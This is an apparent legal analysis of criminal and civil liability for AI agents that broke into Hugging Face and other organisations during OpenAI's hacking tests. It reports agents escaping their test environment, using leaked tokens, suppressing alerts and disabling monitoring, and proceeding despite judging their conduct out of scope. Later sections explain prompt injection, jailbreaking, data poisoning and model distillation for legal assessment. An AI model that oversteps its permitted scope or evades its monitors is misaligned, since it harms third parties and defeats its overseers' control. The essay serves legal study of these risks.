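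On 13 May an OpenAI agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file, and on 26 May agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. The most damaging evidence a prosecutor could find against OpenAI, if it exists, would show that an employee saw this at the time and let similar runs continue.

An AI agent is not an employee, so the usual rules don't attribute its goals to the company. Just Security also writes that where an offence requires someone to act knowingly or wilfully, the unpredictability of generative AI "arguably shields model creators and developers". A developer that understands its models poorly may therefore have a better defence than one that studies them closely.

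### How a second incident differs

The next company will find it harder to say that it did not foresee such an incident. Calo thinks that proving someone could have anticipated one "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Alston & Bird thinks criminal intent would be difficult to prove, but it assumes that the agent or model had not been involved in similar incidents before. The firm says that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis.

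OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Knowing this, OpenAI can't safely assume that its monitors will catch the next break-in.

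These warnings make it easier to prove recklessness, but they establish intent only in extreme cases. English juries, for example, may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow from his actions and he knew this.

Anthropic's figures illustrate how awkward that legal test would be to apply. Six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so the chance that any particular run would do so was tiny. But a company that ran another 141,000 tests under the same conditions could expect about six more break-ins, and at least one would be almost certain. A court would have to decide whether to consider one run or the whole programme, much as it would with a developer that sells a model to a million customers and expects a few of them to be criminals. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began the review and says it is tightening its controls,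 so its rate should fall.

### The Computer Misuse Act

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) examines whether comparable conduct would be a crime in Britain. The law firm thinks section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act would not apply, because nobody seems to have intended to secure unauthorised access.

The wording of the section supports this. An employee who starts a test causes a computer to perform a function and intends the agent to get access to something. But "the access he intends to secure" must be unauthorised, and he must know that it is. OpenAI's staff intended the agent to access test targets, which they were entitled to attack. The Act lets prosecutors prove intent without naming a particular computer, but they would still have to prove that the employee knew he lacked permission.

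Section 3 looks more promising because it treats causing an act as doing it and covers recklessness about whether the act will impair a computer, program or data. But the defendant must still know at the time that the act is unauthorised. Section 3 therefore resembles § 1030(a)(5)(B) in covering recklessness about harm but not about permission.

That knowledge might come after the test has started. Suppose an employee discovers at noon that agents are inside another company's network, but leaves them running until evening because the test is nearly finished. English courts can convict people who create a danger by accident and then do nothing about it. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who woke to find that his cigarette had set fire to his mattress and went to sleep in another room. A prosecutor could argue that the employee is guilty from noon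 onwards for the same reason. On OpenAI's timeline there was no such period, because the company made the connection a week after the break-in had ended.

Section 3ZA covers much more serious damage than the copying of five datasets. An agent that got into a hospital's systems might cause such damage, but here too nobody would be guilty unless a person knew the act was unauthorised.

Companies are also harder to convict in England than in America. Traditionally, a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind has one, though Parliament has been widening the rule to cover more of its senior managers. So an on-call engineer's knowledge might not be enough to convict the company.

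Mishcon de Reya concludes that the law may have a gap, and raises the question of whether it should be an offence "to negligently or recklessly release a system" that can cause real-world cyber harm. The gap is real, but an offence limited to release would not cover these incidents, which all happened in testing. Carelessness alone is never enough for an offence under the Act, so an offence of negligence would be a major change. It might also discourage companies from finding out what their models can do before they sell them. An offence of recklessness would be easier to justify. It could apply to a developer that knows its agents have escaped from an environment and runs them there again without fixing it.

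Parliament could instead amend section 3 to cover people who are reckless about whether they have permission. That would be simpler, but it would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, such as security researchers who are unsure how far a client's consent extends.

### From an order to a vague instruction

The same problem will arise for ordinary users. In Alston & Bird's easiest scenario, the user orders a hack and the user's own intent is enough, as it was for the extortionist who used Claude Code. In its hardest, the agent does something that neither the developer nor the user could have anticipated. Between them are cases in which a user gives an agent a broad or vague instruction and the agent breaks into a system to carry it out.

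Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

Alston & Bird thinks that courts may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable enough for the user's decision to count as knowing participation. They may, but foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and a user who fails to foresee something obvious is careless rather than criminal. Under the CFAA, the man in the Australian case would be guilty only if he intended the agent to get into a part of the system that was closed to him. The British Act would require him to have known that he had no permission.

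Small changes in the facts could change the result. If the agent had told him the class was full and that it could get him a place by cancelling someone else's booking, and he had replied "go ahead", he would have intended the unauthorised act. If he had only said "do whatever it takes", a prosecutor would need more, such as evidence that the agent had done the same thing for him the week before. Many users would approve an agent's requests without reading them. That is careless too, but it is not wilful blindness unless they suspected what the requests contained and chose not to look.

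The July incidents don't fit neatly into any of the three scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave orders to hack, but meant them to apply only inside a test. The attack on Hugging Face looked unforeseeable when Alston & Bird published its advisory on 30 July, but less so after OpenAI disclosed in August that its agents had already broken out of their test environment and taken over an internal service. The evidence now suggests that OpenAI should have taken the risk more seriously, but not that anyone there meant to commit a crime.

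### Whether anyone has faced charges

No criminal charge seems to have followed. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is civil, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

Prosecutors may still be investigating, since Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Above the Law says the Justice Department should be seriously considering a case but probably isn't. It contrasts this with the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony charges for downloading academic articles in bulk. The cases differ on intent, because Swartz meant to download the articles, while no person ordered this break-in.

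Schneier on Security predicts that if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Prosecutors would have had to prove the same intent, but they might have been much slower to accept that the break-in was an accident. Without access to the company's logs and staff, they would have found it hard to tell whether it was.

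## Civil suits and state investigations over AI agents' intrusions

A civil plaintiff only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. Some civil claims, such as negligence, also don't require proof of intent. But a victim who sues under a hacking statute must show that the defendant violated it, including that the defendant had the required mental state. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under § 1030(g) of the CFAA, it would have to prove the same intent as a prosecutor, though to the lower civil standard.

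### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading civil case on AI agents concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an optional assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's own account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

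Perplexity's customers had given its AI assistant access to their Amazon accounts, but on 9 March 2026 the district court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access. The court issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which Facebook users had let another website into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the website broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the website to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can eject him even though his friend gave him permission to use the box.

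By 2 April the district court had stayed the injunction after an order from the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). At the June hearing, one appeal judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which would make Perplexity the one that enters. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", as Stockopedia reported.

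On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The decision depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, but all the traffic to Amazon comes from the user's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They rejected the CDAFA claim for the same reason as the federal one, although California's law defines access more broadly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

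The ruling is narrow because the court did not need to decide whether a user's permission is enough when the site objects, so *Power Ventures* is still good law. The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, predicts that courts will have to examine closely how each provider helps its users, and that a provider could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one legally responsible.

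Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point out that LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Contract law is much less useful against an intruder who never agreed to its target's terms.

The appeal over the injunction is over or nearly over. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit again rejected an attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September Amazon had returned to the district court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Perplexity told the appeal judges something that the activity of its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that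 Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long.

The ruling is little help to OpenAI over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Cooley read the decision as still allowing a company to be treated as accessing a site if it has more control over the agent or if the company's servers contact the site directly.

### LASST v. OpenAI

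Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. It also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as viruses.

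The CDAFA lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue. LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the UCL, a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice.

LASST still needs standing, meaning the right to bring the case, and a private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public on the intrusion. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies, though time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to give briefings like these, so it lost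 little because of the intrusion.

LASST is seeking its legal fees and an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. It doesn't ask for damages, which are not available under the UCL. Because the injunction would cover only knowing access, it would do little to prevent accidents like the July break-in, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about while it was happening. An order to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet would be more useful.

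Knowledge is also the hardest part of the claim to prove. The complaint quotes METR's report on the attack, which found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". To use that finding, LASST would have to persuade a judge to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. That would mean treating the agents more like employees, which fits poorly with LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible for the break-in because the agents are its tools. The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in June and early July are probably better evidence, though they concerned escapes from the test environment rather than an attack on Hugging Face.

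OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and the court does not seem to have ruled yet. The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

### AB 316

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

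Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer database and the shop sues the developer for negligence. Under AB 316, the developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the law creates no new duty. The shop must still prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss, and the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

It therefore helps LASST show that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did, but not that OpenAI knew about it. LASST has to prove that knowledge, and OpenAI can deny it without blaming the AI by saying that none of its staff knew. OpenAI may also object that the section covers harm "to the plaintiff", while its agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would presumably answer that its lost staff time is also a harm.

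With AB 316, California's legislature settled in advance that defendants can't use an AI agent's autonomy as an excuse, without requiring developers to test, report or register anything. Supporters of existing law could say the statute was unnecessary, since the Ninth Circuit called an agent a tool without a new statute and other courts might have rejected the autonomy excuse in the same way. But a federal court's reading of the CFAA doesn't bind a California judge deciding a negligence case.

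### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI has created a public nuisance and that it broke the UCL by misleading users and the public about its testing. Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, civil penalties and any profits from the practices he complains of. He has standing because an attorney general can bring both claims without showing that the state lost money.

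The introduction to the California Attorney General's complaint repeatedly calls the events a "cyberattack", but the first page cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code's nuisance section, not the state's hacking statute, the CDAFA. The complaint could still rely on the CDAFA, since a UCL claim can borrow that statute without citing it on the first page. However, the complaint emphasizes carelessness, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General's lawyers seem to have concluded that carelessness and misleading promises would be easier to prove than knowing access.

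The promises matter because a statement can violate the UCL if it is likely to mislead people, even if the speaker didn't mean to deceive. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This is a sensible claim against OpenAI, but a poor substitute for a rule about testing, because a developer that ran the same tests and never said anything about them would face much less legal risk.

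The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. This law predates computers, and courts have applied it to dangerous business practices. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

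OpenAI will probably argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public. The state can point to the number of organisations affected. The state's complaint lists intrusions at the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state also argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. A court may find that argument too speculative, but the agents' more than 80 losses of control are hard to describe as an isolated accident.

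According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He also said the company had strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed reports. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence, because a polluter can't excuse itself by naming others, but it is a better argument for a rule that applies to every lab. As of early December, the court does not seem to have ruled on anything in the case.

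### Penalties and injunctions

The UCL lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

The real count could be very different, because the statute doesn't say what counts as one violation. The table shows how much the total depends on what a judge decides to count. The number of people in the last row is invented.

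| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An incident in which OpenAI lost control of its agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A person who saw a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

The last method is closest to the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public. California courts used a similar method in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. They counted misleading communications at $1,250 each, and the penalty came to $302 million even after an appeal. The total could also be well below $400,000, because losing control of an agent isn't always a break-in, a judge may treat the two defendants as one, and $2,500 is only the maximum.

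The state's claim to OpenAI's profits is even harder to value, because OpenAI doesn't sell its tests. Bonta would probably have to argue that careless testing let the company release better models sooner.

An injunction could change more than a fine because it would impose a duty to prevent further attacks, which the hacking statutes don't. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests properly, monitor agents while they run, stop tests when an alert goes off and report any escape to the state. If OpenAI disobeyed, the court could punish it for contempt without the state having to prove another nuisance.

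But a court order would bind only OpenAI, while Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into other organisations' systems. It might also take years to get, and the judge would have to write technical requirements that still made sense by then. A settlement would be quicker and would let OpenAI negotiate its own safety rules.

### Other investigations

Florida is seeking a far more drastic order than California is. Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 September Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight. He made the request in a lawsuit the state filed in June over ChatGPT.

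Alabama has issued a subpoena, state attorneys general have sent a letter, and there is a Senate inquiry. These differ in force. A company that ignores a subpoena may have to explain itself to a judge, but it can ignore a letter at little legal risk. A Senate inquiry can lead to new legislation but can't award compensation.

California's investigation suggests that a subpoena has limits too. It produced the figure of more than 80 incidents, but the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI otherwise sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state therefore had to sue without being sure how many break-ins there had been, despite its broad powers to demand documents.

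### Negligence and product liability

Negligence seems the most natural claim for an accidental break-in, but the victim has to bring it. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong, because OpenAI kept testing after several warnings. OpenAI would reply that it had tried to isolate the agents and that its staff did not understand how serious the warnings were.

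The type of loss is a bigger problem, because California courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face's main costs were probably those of investigating the break-in and replacing exposed credentials. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that running commands on 41 of its machines damaged them, but copying files is harder to describe as damage.

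The CFAA and the CDAFA compensate victims for the cost of investigating an intrusion, but they require intent or knowledge. The victim of an accidental break-in may therefore be unable to recover that cost, because negligence law covers accidents but not this kind of loss. This gap in existing law would matter less if an agent crashed a hospital's systems and a patient died, because negligence law compensates physical harm.

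Strict product liability does not require carelessness, and plaintiffs already use it against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn as well as negligence. Florida's suit claims strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But product liability normally applies only to products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT, the subject of Florida's suit, to the public, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Product liability also limits claims for financial loss in much the same way as negligence does.

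| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | What a court can order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA, § 1030(g) | Anyone who suffers damage or loss | For a break-in, intentional access without permission | Compensation, injunction |
| CDAFA | Owner or lessee of the computer or data | Knowing access without permission | Compensation, injunction |
| UCL | The attorney general, or a private party that lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or misleading practice | Injunction, return of money; penalties only in public cases |
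| Public nuisance | Public officials, or a private party with a special injury | Unreasonable harm affecting many people | An end to the nuisance, or money to clean it up |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty | Carelessness that caused a loss | Compensation, but rarely for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Someone the product injured | A defective product on the market | Compensation for injury or damage to other property |

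### When the victim does not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for the company's inaction. One possible reason is that AI companies often depend on one another as customers and partners. Another is that a lawsuit would let OpenAI's lawyers demand documents about Hugging Face's own security, including how its credentials leaked. The legal costs might also exceed anything Hugging Face could recover.

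Other victims may not know that they have a claim. The victims of Anthropic's models learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. A company that expected to be sued over every intrusion it disclosed might search its records less carefully.

LASST and California can sue without Hugging Face's agreement, but neither can recover Hugging Face's costs. If Hugging Face never sues, OpenAI may pay nothing towards the clean-up unless the two companies settle privately. Hugging Face can still change its mind until July 2028, because the CFAA gives victims two years to sue.

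## Attacks that trick, corrupt or copy a model through ordinary access

Attackers can also target AI systems, and they don't always have to break in. They may type into a chatbot as any customer would, or put up a web page and wait for an AI agent to read it. Most CFAA offences require access without permission, so they fit these attacks badly. The main exception is (a)(5)(A), which covers sending code or commands in order to cause damage. The Act defines damage as harm to data, programs or systems, so losing money doesn't count.

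### How the attacks work

A misleading input is one altered to make a model get it wrong. Researchers fooled Cylance, an antivirus program that uses machine learning, by adding harmless code from a gaming repository to ransomware. Others put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a vision system for self-driving cars read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI agent may mistake for instructions from its owner. He might hide a line in an email telling the agent to send him the owner's files. Some writers also use the term for jailbreaking, in which a user types manipulative text into a chatbot to make it break its rules.

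Data poisoning means planting bad examples in the material a model learns from. In one experiment, researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset and changed the dosages for a tenth of the patients by 359%. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public, and within 24 hours of its release trolls had taught it to post racist comments.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require access to the original model's weights. By 2020 researchers had copied image-recognition models from companies such as Microsoft and Google with more than 80% accuracy, for less than $3. A related technique recovers private training data, and researchers have used it to work out patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended treatments.

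### What lawyers and researchers concluded

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, thought the CFAA plausibly covered several of these attacks. For example, a prosecutor could argue that poisoned examples are "code" that damages a model. They thought systems like Tay were a harder case, because it is difficult to say when a chatbot designed to learn from everyone has been damaged by what someone told it.

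Their argument about misleading inputs was weaker. They suggested that if a criminal alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a higher amount, the money the bank loses could count as damage. But the CFAA treats damage and loss as different things, and the software works as well after the fraud as it did before. Prosecutors hardly need the Act here anyway, because the criminal has committed bank fraud.

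They were more doubtful that existing law covers copying a model. Copyright protects how code is written rather than what it does, so a rebuilt model is unlikely to infringe it. Trade-secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only the customer who agreed to it, not other people who use a copy that the customer publishes.

Two years later, in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined whether researchers might commit a crime by testing a system with any of eight types of attack. They assumed that the researcher was a legitimate customer bound by terms of service like Google's. Appeals courts disagreed at the time about whether breaking such terms could make access a crime, so they assessed each attack under both a broad and a narrow reading of § 1030(a)(2). Copying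 or poisoning a model was possibly an offence on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, because the customer hadn't got past any technical barrier.

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading in *Van Buren*, and in 2021 it largely did. Most of the possible offences they listed under the broad reading are therefore no longer a serious risk.

Their conclusions about damage did not depend on that case. They thought poisoning would probably violate (a)(5)(A), and so would "reprogramming" a model to do a job its owner never intended, such as making an image classifier count squares. The second conclusion is doubtful, because a classifier that counts squares for one customer still works normally for everyone else. The same is true after a misleading input, which they did not count as damage.

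In July 2022 a group of lawyers, officials, researchers and company staff met to discuss the same problems. Their report, Musser, Spring and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), advises against amending hacking law to cover attacks on AI. They accepted that many such attacks may fall outside the CFAA, but thought malicious ones were probably already illegal. Someone who tapes over a stop sign and causes a crash could be charged with endangerment, and someone who tricks a model to get money could be charged with wire fraud. They also worried that a crime of "AI hacking" would be too broad, as critics have long said of the CFAA.

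This careful version of the argument from existing law works well for attacks that hurt people or take their money. It works less well for attacks that harm only the model's owner, such as copying, because the owner may struggle to identify any property that the attacker took.

The workshop also considered whether the law requires anyone to prevent these attacks. Musser and colleagues found no American law that imposes clear security duties on most companies. The Federal Trade Commission has claimed the power to act against firms with unreasonable security, and could accuse a developer of deception for exaggerating how robust its model was. But the extent of that power is uncertain.

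The table applies American law as it stands after *Van Buren*. Few of these questions have reached a court, so most of the answers are predictions.

| Attack | Access without permission? | Damage under (a)(5)(A)? | Other law that might apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading input | Usually not | No, because the model still works | Fraud if the attacker gets money; endangerment if he puts people at risk |
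| Hidden instructions to an agent | Probably, if the agent hands over private data | Yes, if the attacker meant the agent to delete or corrupt something | Fraud; trade secrets, depending on what he takes |
| Jailbreaking | Probably not, unless it exposes data closed to the user | No | Contract |
| Poisoned training data | Not if anyone may contribute | Probably | Contract, if the attacker agreed to terms |
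| Recovering training data | Probably not | No | Copyright in images or audio; privacy law |
| Copying by repeated queries | Not with an ordinary account; possibly after a ban | No | Contract; trade secrets, with difficulty; copyright is unlikely |

The damage offence could also cover an artist who subtly alters the pictures on her own website so that they spoil any model a company trains on them without her permission. She intends to impair a program, and she has made the pictures available to the computer that collects them. Her best defence may be that she didn't cause the transmission, because the company collected the pictures itself.

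British law probably reaches further. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers impairing the operation of a program or the "reliability" of data, which describes poisoning well. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer argued that anyone with an email server consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent did not extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a company offering a public chatbot does not consent to messages sent to disrupt it.

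### Prompt injection and the gates test

Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that jailbreaking a model can be unauthorised access. The argument relies on the *Van Buren* test, under which authorisation depends on whether a gate is up or down. Developers write code that stops a model from producing certain content, so a user who deliberately defeats that code has gone through a closed gate. On this view, the user still obtains information from a computer even if the model composes the answer on the spot instead of fetching it from a file.

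Kilovaty compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a website form to make the database behind it reveal or change restricted records. SQL injection is plainly illegal, and both techniques use carefully chosen text to make a system do something its code should prevent.

But the gate in *Van Buren* separated parts of a computer that a person could enter from parts that he couldn't. A chatbot's customer has permission to send it prompts and read its answers. The safety rules limit what the model will write, which is closer to a restriction on how the customer uses the chatbot. The Act also defines exceeding authorised access as obtaining or altering information "in the computer" that the user isn't entitled to obtain or alter. Bomb-making instructions that a model has just composed were arguably never "in the computer". In an SQL injection attack, the records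 already exist and the attacker has no right to see them.

Kilovaty recognises some of these difficulties. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a mere "speed bump", and it is hard to say which describes a model that refuses a request but complies when the user adds a string of odd symbols. Kilovaty suggests that courts may need a new approach to authorisation that gives more weight to the user's state of mind and the kind of content produced. The argument does seem to need that change, but Congress would have to make it. The present Act does not distinguish between a user who wants malware and one who wants a rude poem, so calling jailbreaking "undoubtedly" unauthorised goes too far.

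The argument is much stronger where a model can reach private data. If a customer persuades a company's support chatbot to show him another customer's records, he has obtained information in the computer that was off-limits to him. He might reply that the chatbot was the only barrier and that it gave him access, but this may fail because the Utah court thought guessing the addresses of obviously sensitive pages could be unauthorised access even without password protection.

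Existing law covers hidden instructions even more clearly. An attacker who plants a line in an email to get someone's files has no right to those files, and he uses the owner's AI agent to fetch them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), he is as guilty as if he had fetched them himself. If he tells the agent to delete the files, the email is a command sent to cause damage, which fits § 1030(a)(5)(A) almost word for word. In Britain, the offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers the theft of the files. Prosecuting this attack requires no new offence, though tracing the person who planted the text may be difficult.

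Courts have had few chances to decide any of this. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompt injection to extract trade secrets from its model. OpenEvidence made four claims, which suggests that no single one clearly applied: theft of trade secrets, breach of contract, unauthorised access under the CFAA, and circumvention of technical protections under copyright law (Patently-O, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025).

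### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Most developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and many also learn from their rivals' models. Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The dispute over distillation in 2026 was about its scale and the efforts to disguise it.

On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China, saying that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get round its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

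In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Actual use was probably less even, since new accounts may have replaced banned ones, but an individual account in such a campaign could still look like an ordinary customer.

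Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), then supported the companies' account in a joint September advisory. They named the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI (or Zhipu), and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. The agencies also described a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access and hide who is using it. A Chinese government spokesperson told the United States to "refrain from making false accusations and smearing China", according to IIPLA's *U.S. Officials Accuse Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft*.

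The advisory is useful evidence that the campaigns happened, but it would need more detail to persuade a court. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Perhaps the agencies meant a later version of R1. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so distilling that model required no false account.

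Copying a model may spread its hacking ability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, described an American developer's finding that the newest downloadable model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The agencies say Zhipu distilled billions of tokens from American models. But they don't show how much of its model's hacking skill came from distillation, and DeepSeek built very capable models despite relatively few exchanges with Claude.

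### Whether distillation breaks the law

NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies gained "unauthorized access", in violation of terms of use. After *Van Buren*, breaking terms of use does not usually make access unauthorised under the CFAA. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation itself is neither theft nor hacking, but that the methods a distiller uses to keep its access may be criminal. Developers often close accounts they suspect of distillation, and a lab that returns under a false name is evading an actual block on its access.

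Sokhansanj relies on *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of people who typed other people's credentials into a public state website to extract protected records. The comparison is imperfect, because a lab with a fake account gets the same sort of answers as any paying customer. *Power Ventures* may help a developer more, because the defendant there broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after the company told it to stop. But a lab that buys access from a transfer station may never have been banned, and the developer would have to prove that the lab knew it wasn't allowed access.

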